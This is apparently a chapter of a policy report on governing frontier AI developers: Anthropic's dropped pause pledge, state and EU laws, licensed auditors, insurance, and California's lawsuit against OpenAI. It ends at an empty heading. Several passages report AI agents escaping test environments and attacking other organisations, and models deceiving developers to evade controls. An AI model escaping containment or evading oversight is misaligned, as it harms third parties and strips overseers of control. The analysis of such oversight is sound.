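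On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* and abandoned its best-known promise. In the 2024 edition, Anthropic had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 edition still allowed the company to deploy a model beyond a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. People reasonably understood this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

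The pledge always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly malicious developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to press the American government to act. Williams and Freund point out that the exception made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

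Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework kept the existing safeguards, but the most demanding future ones, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

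These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, even though Anthropic fears that situation most and gives it as the reason for the change. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the promises don't cover, but it has not promised to.

According to Anthropic, a company that stopped alone would let the least careful developers set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is coherent, but it holds only if Anthropic reduces the danger from other companies by more than it adds itself. Suppose that Anthropic's models add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its competitors' models add four. If Anthropic stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls from five to four. The total rises only if the competitors' share then goes above five, for instance because they take Anthropic's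 customers and no longer feel pressure to match its safeguards. Anthropic may be reducing the danger by more than it adds, but nobody can measure either amount, and the company making the estimate profits from continuing.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but uncertain test results made a weak case, and American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to implement the highest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund report a further reason, that the old policy discouraged honesty because declaring a threshold crossed could have forced Anthropic into a costly pause.

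This last reason is persuasive, but it also supports a different remedy. If a company is under pressure to misjudge its own models, it could have someone independent judge them and leave the consequence in place. Anthropic instead removed the consequence and still judges its models itself. It argues that no well-established organisations exist for reviewing such reports. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to work with them.

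Both researchers disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the pledge made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have alerted the public in a way that a report concluding "the risk is high, but we are going ahead" would not. They worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments and use Anthropic as an excuse. They came to see the change more favourably because they had never thought a pause likely, and they considered it better for Anthropic to admit this than to keep a promise it would not honour. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain its decisions to proceed. Even so, they concluded that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework".

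On 10 February, Anthropic stated that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 and kept only a much higher one. The change may have made little practical difference, because Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the same risk voluntarily. But when a company removes a limit just as it comes close to reaching it, outsiders have little reason to rely on the next one.

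Anthropic explained the change much better than it consulted on it. Its reasons were full and unusually frank, including about which of its hopes had failed, whereas the New York Stock Exchange gave Harold Silver no reasons. The amendment procedure required the board's approval and a discussion with the Trust, and Anthropic announced the new policy on the day it took effect. Readers then noticed unclear wording on two points, which the company corrected in April. A month of public comment beforehand would probably have caught both, and would have let critics argue about the pledge before the decision was final.

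Nobody could appeal the change. An employee could not call it a breach, because the board had approved it under the policy's own procedure. Anyone who had joined the company, supported it or bought its products because of the pledge could only complain publicly or leave.

### Where sport is a poor guide

An AI developer's safety framework binds the company that wrote it, so everyone else wants protection from rules that are too lax, whereas skaters bound by the International Skating Union's rules want protection from rules that are too strict. This reverses most of the conditions that made conditional autonomy work in sport. A banned skater can appeal, but when a model passes a safety assessment too easily, no one has a grievance until it does harm. The company can also amend a framework it finds inconvenient without going to a tribunal.

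The people at risk from a model have no contract with its developer. Even the arbitration agreement that Pechstein signed gave her a hearing before a panel, and her case eventually reached a judge. Someone poisoned by a terrorist who had a model's help has no private body to complain to. Most victims will never know which safeguard failed, or that the company had promised a better one.

Competition also affects developers differently from sports federations. A federation without a rival loses no skaters when it tightens its anti-doping rules, and those rules bind every competitor. A developer that tightens its framework binds only itself and may lose customers and staff. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Some of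 this is self-serving, but a code that covers one firm does face more competitive pressure than one that covers a whole sport.

Finally, some of the possible harm is irreversible. Courts could award Pechstein costs and annul the ban on Matuzalem, though even these remedies came late. Nobody can recall a stolen model or undo a pandemic. The D.C. Circuit's reason for making FINRA wait for SEC review before expelling a firm applies much more strongly to a dangerous release, where independent review is useful mainly if it comes first.

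### What carries over

The argument for letting developers write rules is the same one that federations make, that they know their field. Developers have the models, the test results and many of the best researchers, and a legislature could not have designed Anthropic's classifiers. But this argument supports less deference to developers than to the boxing referee, who had seen the low blow, because Anthropic itself says that the science of testing models cannot yet give decisive answers. Its expertise is a good reason to let it design safeguards, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone whether an uncertain result is safe enough.

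AI developers have almost the same conflict of interest as sports federations. The difference is that a federation that licenses events competing with its own profits from being strict, while a developer that clears its own models for sale profits from being lenient. Even an honest person in either position can reach the convenient answer without noticing. In sport, the European judges dealt with this by requiring clear criteria, fixed in advance, that someone else could check. AI developers have been moving away from fixed criteria. Anthropic used to specify lists of controls for future models and now prefers to ask for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. This avoids rigid rules that may soon be out of date, but it makes the result depend more on who applies the standard. As Anthropic acknowledges, one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

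The public also relies on safety frameworks, as it does on other private standards. American towns copied the National Electrical Code into law, and legislators have since built on the frameworks in statutes that require developers to publish them. People also chose employers and formed views about regulation partly because of what developers promised in them. When others rely on a private rule in this way, its author owes them at least notice and reasons before changing it.

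### Rules for the whole industry

Anthropic concludes that third parties should eventually govern all frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. It suggests that, in the meantime, independent standards bodies and auditors could do some of this on a voluntary basis. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. The companies have made more progress in exploring this oversight than in giving outsiders the power to stop them.

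The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the obvious place to set common rules. It publishes guidance on testing and safeguards and helps its members share information about threats, but it does not rule on whether members have followed their own frameworks. The chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care suggests that meetings and shared principles will do little to improve the conduct of the least careful members unless someone checks on them. Any joint limit on what members may release would have to comply with competition law.

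Outside evaluators could supply some of the checking. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for evaluators from other organisations to work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Someone inside can see failed tests and near misses that never reach a published report, which is close to what made nuclear operators' inspections useful. But the evaluators would depend on the company for access, and might lose it after a harsh finding. The Gujarat trial suggests that someone other than the developer should choose and pay them. The evaluators would also need the right to publish and to be heard before a release.

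On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord brings in a public authority, which the companies' own frameworks lack, but it gives no one the power to withdraw a developer's permission to operate. If each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement will repeat the mistake Gujarat's regulator made. A president's signature may also reassure people more than the controls justify.

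The evaluator pledges and the accord were only weeks old in early October 2026, too new to judge by results. The companies could show that they intend to keep these commitments by naming the evaluators and auditors, publishing the terms they work under, and letting them report findings the companies dislike.

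## Public standards and licensed verifiers for AI developers

The White House accord left enforcement to the companies that signed it. Legislators elsewhere have begun to give AI developers' promises legal force. The mildest laws make a developer publish and follow its safety framework. Stricter ones require an outside audit or put a public supervisor over the developer. California officials have proposed that the state write the safety standards itself.

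### A duty to keep one's own promises

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first American law of this kind, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The largest developers already had frameworks, but the California Legislature said in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that it was acting because not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public. The Act covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

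These large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the company's internal use of its own models. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them.

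The developer still writes the standard, because SB 53 requires it to describe its thresholds but doesn't limit where it sets them. A company could choose thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years. It can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and published its reasons the same day.

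Making a company's own promises enforceable also gives it a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a company that finished its tests three days late, as Anthropic once did, could face a fine, while a rival that had promised tests "at appropriate intervals" would not be in breach. Courts can set a small fine for a small breach, but a cautious lawyer would still advise the first company to make its promises vaguer in the next edition.

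The Act requires no outside audit, leaving the developer mainly to check its own compliance. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Employees can take evidence of a violation to the state's attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Unlike Anthropic's internal channel, this lets them complain to someone outside the company.

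The duty to report accidents is narrow too. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm, usually death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without causing harm, but only if the deception shows increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (September 2026) described several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations over the internet. A developer could probably argue that it did not have to report such an attack if nobody was hurt.

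A developer that fails to publish, report or follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). In the compliance model, this penalty is the fine *F*, and the value of recognition *R* is zero because developers need no licence that California could withdraw. A developer just above the revenue threshold takes in about $42 million a month. If one model earned half of that, delaying it for a month to keep a promise would cost about $21 million in revenue. Breaking the promise would be cheaper even if detection were certain, unless the attorney general could prove about 21 separate violations. Developers probably fear losing customers, staff or lawsuits more than they fear the fine.

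Legislators had considered much larger penalties. Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and linked fines to the cost of computing. The fine could have reached 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

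The best defence of SB 53 is that legislators knew too little to do more. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. The Act lets developers design their own precautions while producing evidence that later laws can use. This is a good reason to start with disclosure, but it also implies that the law should become stricter as the evidence comes in. Singer and colleagues want better outside assessment and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

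### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of California's law, including its definition of a large developer. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main differences. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can make rules, for example requiring developers to publish more after an incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators first passed allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

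An office that can make rules improves on California's arrangement because it can respond when companies find ways to comply without revealing much. But its power seems aimed at reporting and publication, so developers still decide how much risk is acceptable.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which adds an outside audit. The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and the developer has to publish the report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the developer may make any redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

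The auditor may therefore discover something that the state never learns. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator received the auditors' readings, and Britain's Press Recognition Panel reads a sample of Impress's case files. Illinois could fix this by giving a few officials confidential access to the full reports, which would not expose trade secrets to the public. Otherwise, keeping the documents will mainly help investigators who already have legal grounds to demand them.

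### The European code of practice

The European Union backs developers' frameworks with legal duties. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the "systemic" risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025.

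The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models are too broad to follow without more detail, which a code of practice supplies. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, and the European Commission judged it adequate. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the rest must show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

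Each signatory still writes its own framework and defines its own levels of risk, but the code requires all of them to assess four named dangers. One is harmful manipulation, which explains why OpenAI's second framework includes it after the company had dropped it from its first. Signatories must normally also let independent evaluators test a model, but they choose the evaluators and can go without if they search properly and find nobody qualified.

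Developers send their frameworks and their reports on each model to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

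This comes closest, of the laws in force, to the third part of the test, a public standard with supervision. Both *F* and *R* are large enough to matter to a developer, and the authority can collect its own evidence. It is also co-regulation in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense, because the industry supplies much of the detail and a public body can reject the result. But the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so there is little record to judge. Withdrawing a model that millions of Europeans use at work would be nearly as hard as ending FINRA's recognition, so the Commission will probably rely more on smaller powers, such as ordering another test before a release.

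### Regulatory markets and private governance

Any public supervisor must compete with companies to hire people who understand frontier models. Three people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* have since moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's Office of Emergency Services. Some scholars therefore want the state to license private bodies, now usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to do the technical checking.

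Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea as "regulatory markets". She set it out in 2019 with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The scheme has four steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve that outcome.
3. Every developer has to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one.
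4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Dean Ball, the adviser on *Trust but Verify* who later joined OpenAI, proposed a voluntary version that he calls "private governance". A developer that accepts oversight from a licensed private body receives protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If the government withdraws the body's licence, the developers under it lose that protection. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that criticises both schemes.

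Supporters argue that private verifiers know the technology better than an agency can, and that competition will make them improve their methods as models change. Ball's version also gives companies a strong reason to join, and press regulation in Britain failed for lack of one. But this incentive would make it harder for people injured by a model to sue, and they are not party to the arrangement.

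Hadfield's fourth step is the hardest to apply to catastrophic risk. A government can withdraw a verifier's licence if the self-driving cars it oversees crash too often, but it cannot wait for pandemics to identify bad verifiers. Even ten years without a disaster are weak evidence that an operator is careful, so the government would have to judge verifiers by their methods. That requires much of the expertise it was trying to do without. Licensing reduces the number of experts a state must employ, perhaps from hundreds to dozens, but the state still needs some to tell good verifiers from bad ones.

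Legislatures have started to experiment anyway. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help a company in court but won't shield it completely. Virginia told a state commission to study the model. In July, members of both parties in the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. How much control those overseers have would matter, because the private nondelegation doctrine that threatens the horseracing regulator applies to any federal scheme that gives power to private bodies.

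### What California enacted in September 2026

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as something close to Ball's bargain, but the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how much it changed. At first, the bill would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers for three years at a time. In a lawsuit over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

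The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself. The state Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which seldom agree on liability, both opposed the bill. Legislators removed the liability shield and replaced the attorney general with a new state commission. In a later draft, the commission would have developed standards for assessing AI systems, but legislators then removed it too.

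Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will decide which AI auditors have enough expertise and independence to be IVOs. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending that status, for instance after a conflict of interest, a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Every IVO must report to the agency and the legislature each year.

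The Act does not require developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), and it gives no protection from liability to those that do. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of a lawsuit. California will evaluate the verifiers but not specify how safe a model must be. A developer that fails an assessment can still release the model, and the Act does not require anyone to tell the public about the failure.

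AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates a larger group, namely anyone who audits an AI system's internal controls for compliance with state law. Mondaq describes the two Acts as tiers, with compulsory registration for all such auditors and voluntary IVO status above it. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires an audit report to describe each deficiency, possible remedies, and any gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. The last requirement is valuable because it makes it harder for an auditor to hide how little the company let it see. But the report goes to the company that ordered it, not to the state.

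Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The New York Stock Exchange gave Harold Silver no such notice or chance to respond.

Days later, Newsom brought the deadlines forward by about a year. His *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September, gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs and until 1 December 2027 to open the register of auditors. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins on 1 January 2029, because the statute sets that date.

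These laws establish a profession of AI auditors before there is much work for them, since California does not yet require frontier developers to have an audit. This may be deliberate, as it makes sense to have rules for auditors before developers are required to hire them. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If audits never become mandatory, though, IVO status may end up like recognition for British newspapers, which has a careful procedure that few of the important companies use.

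### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Under most of these schemes, the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. AI Frontiers considers this the main flaw in the approach. Suppose a certificate is worth $30 million to a developer, and two licensed verifiers charge the same fee. The strict one would require $5 million of extra safety work and the lenient one $1 million. Choosing the lenient verifier saves $4 million, but the developer loses its certificate if the state catches that verifier and cancels the certificates it issued. The expected loss exceeds the saving only if the chance of this is above 4/30, or about 13 per cent. If the chance is lower, the strict verifier loses its customers, and competition makes standards worse.

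Even an honest verifier can feel this pressure. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR is a nonprofit with a good reputation, so a firm that depends on audit fees would presumably feel the pressure more.

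California has so far relied on independence rules. SB 813 lets the company under assessment pay an IVO at market rates, but no payment may depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own work and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the client within the past year. Auditors may not seek a job with the client during the audit, but they can apply as soon as it ends, because legislators dropped a provision in an earlier draft that barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards.

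Such rules stop the crudest arrangements, but the hope of being hired again can still influence verifiers, and it requires no written term and leaves no evidence. Gujarat also had formal safeguards, but auditors there still filed false reports.

The alternative with the best evidence, from the Gujarat trial, is for a public authority to assign and pay verifiers. For AI, the state could collect a fee from each developer and pick a verifier from its list. Random choice works best when verifiers are roughly interchangeable, but few organisations can test a frontier model for biological weapons risk, and a random draw might assign that test to a cybersecurity firm. The state could first narrow the list to verifiers with the right skills and then choose among them at random. It would also need to repeat some of the tests, because a verifier with guaranteed work and a fixed fee has little reason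 to be thorough.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger may have to pay for the damage, so it has its own money at stake in a way that an auditor does not. It would inspect developers and charge careless ones more. There is some support for this in the nuclear industry, where the mutual insurer can raise a plant's premiums after a poor grade from INPO.

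Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. A careful developer might have a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster each year and a careless one 0.3 per cent. If their policies pay up to $1 billion, the insurer expects to pay $2 million a year more for the careless developer and will charge it about that much extra. But if the disaster would do $50 billion of damage, carelessness adds $100 million a year in expected harm, and the extra premium is only 2 per cent of that. Insurers would also have almost no past losses to estimate these probabilities from. Compulsory insurance would probably improve care against smaller, more frequent harms, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and compensate some of the victims. It is too weak to replace testing for catastrophic risk, but a state could require both insurance and assigned verifiers.

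### California's November proposals

Newsom's September order also asked officials to study stronger laws. The Government Operations Agency prepared a report after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Hadfield. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the report's recommendations on 18 November. They have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them, and legislators can introduce new bills starting 7 December.

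The report's central proposal is that the state should set baseline safety standards for AI companies, drawing on national and international ones. Following its own framework would no longer be enough for a developer. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and apply them throughout training, development and release. The IVOs would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency. This requirement would avoid the gap in the Illinois law.

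CalMatters lists further recommendations:

- The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacks independence or skill, and should consider assigning IVOs to developers itself.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, and more kinds of incident would count.
- Protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the government could limit the use of AI to design AI.
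- A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

While audits are voluntary, the surcharge on them would discourage the developers most willing to be audited. It would do less damage once audits were compulsory, but a charge on computing power or revenue would raise the same money without making safety checks more expensive.

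The proposal that attracted the most attention would let officials order the shutdown of a model. UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

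Shutting down a model before review reverses the sequence that the D.C. Circuit required in the Alpine case. The difference is justified because a mistaken shutdown costs a developer some days of revenue, not its whole business, while waiting for a judge could do far more harm if officials were right. A public authority, not a private one, would also make the decision. A shutdown could still seriously harm hospitals or businesses that depend on the model, so a court should hear any challenge within days. A shutdown also can't stop copies that the developer no longer controls, including copies of models whose files anyone can download.

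### Objections from industry

Meta, Google, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against SB 53, a much milder measure, because they wanted uniform federal rules, according to the San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz saw some merit in the bill but feared it would set a precedent for states to lead instead of Congress. Anthropic supported SB 53, though it too considered federal standards essential to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

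The complaint that state laws create a patchwork is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a company can satisfy both by reporting to each state within 72 hours. It would be stronger against the November proposals. If California and New York each set safety standards and required different tests, developers might use their few experts to repeat similar work, and the two states could demand incompatible safeguards. California could reduce this risk by accepting equivalent tests from elsewhere, as SB 813 already tells the agency to do with audits where practicable. The complaint would also be more convincing if the companies making it backed a federal law with real supervision, which the FRONTIER Act gives them a chance to do.

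Industry groups have also argued that auditing is not ready for regulation. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed AB 1405. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". She told legislators that no objective standards existed for judging an AI auditor, and that a register without them would produce audits of doubtful quality and "breed distrust".

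Anthropic has admitted that tests for dangerous capabilities often cannot settle whether a model is safe, and an official licence could make an uncertain result look more reliable than it is. But developers already rely on their own assessments when they release models, and those are subject to the same uncertainty. If the science is too immature for an independent verifier to judge a model, the company selling the model cannot reliably clear it alone either. California can respond by starting with what an auditor can check now, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, reported the results accurately and kept its models secure. Standards for acceptable danger will take longer, and the state will have to revise them as the tests improve.

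## Courts and complaints over AI safety commitments

Two days before Governor Newsom announced his proposals for state safety standards, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under laws that long predate the AI industry. Courts can hear cases about a developer's safety commitments even where no AI statute applies, because general law on business practices, negligence and nuisance covers what AI companies say and do. What a judge can do about a broken commitment depends a good deal on who sued.

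### People v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Bonta filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies first on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave customers and the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely, tested them in secure environments and kept its experiments under constant oversight. He says the company deliberately left safeguards off the models it was experimenting with, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped,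 and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

His other claim is public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible damage to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This claim doesn't require a false statement, so it could succeed against a developer that had promised nothing. Its outcome is also harder to predict. In 2017 a California appeal court held paint companies liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for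 homes while knowing the danger. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to a drug company's marketing of opioids. Bonta has to persuade a judge that careless software testing is more like promoting lead paint than marketing opioids.

He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the nuisance, return money it acquired through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 for each violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the judge counted 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion if she counted a million users who had each received a misleading assurance. California courts have counted individual messages before. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson &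 Johnson, at $1,250 for each violation, over misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants.

Bonta brought neither claim under SB 53, the state law that makes developers follow their own frameworks. SB 53 could still enter the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges in general terms that OpenAI broke its internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), which the site labels AI-assisted, reports that Bonta cites the continuous monitoring described in the company's Preparedness Framework.

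OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he adds that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it will keep working with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that OpenAI has cooperated, accusing it of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

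*California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November. The case had apparently not moved beyond the complaint by then.

### Injured people, investors and developers

People harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence or over a defective product. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also includes a claim for "negligent undertaking", a doctrine that suits safety commitments especially well. A company that takes on a task to protect other people, even voluntarily, must perform it with reasonable care. If it doesn't, it can be liable to a stranger when its carelessness increased the danger or when someone was harmed because they relied on the company to do the task. A developer that promises to screen requests for weapons advice has arguably taken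 on such a task.

A reporting channel might count too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman who sent OpenAI a notice of abuse about another user. She alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. If she proves this, OpenAI may struggle to convince a judge that it could not have foreseen the danger. Victims of a larger disaster would find it harder to make their case, because they would have to show which safeguard failed and that it would otherwise have protected them.

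Investors can sue if a company misled them about safety and they lost money as a result. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. Shareholders can also sue directors who made no real effort to monitor a danger central to the business. Delaware's highest court allowed such a case in 2019 against the board of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. But a company can protect itself against investors' lawsuits by warning them of the risks. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a November 2026 SEC filing that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. This warning makes it harder for shareholders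 to complain later, but it doesn't help anyone else who is harmed.

Developers can also challenge regulators in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated free speech rights by making social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. A developer could make a similar argument against a requirement to publish its safety framework, though facts about testing are less contentious than opinions about hate speech.

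A developer that the European Commission fines under the AI Act can ask the EU's courts to cancel or reduce the fine, but the courts can also increase it. This gives judges more control over the amount than *Seraing* gives them over the facts in an arbitral award. Suing does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so the developer has to request a suspension separately. People who think the fine is too low can almost never challenge it in these courts, because a private party can normally challenge an EU decision addressed to someone else only if the decision affects that party directly and individually.

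### The 2025 memorandum

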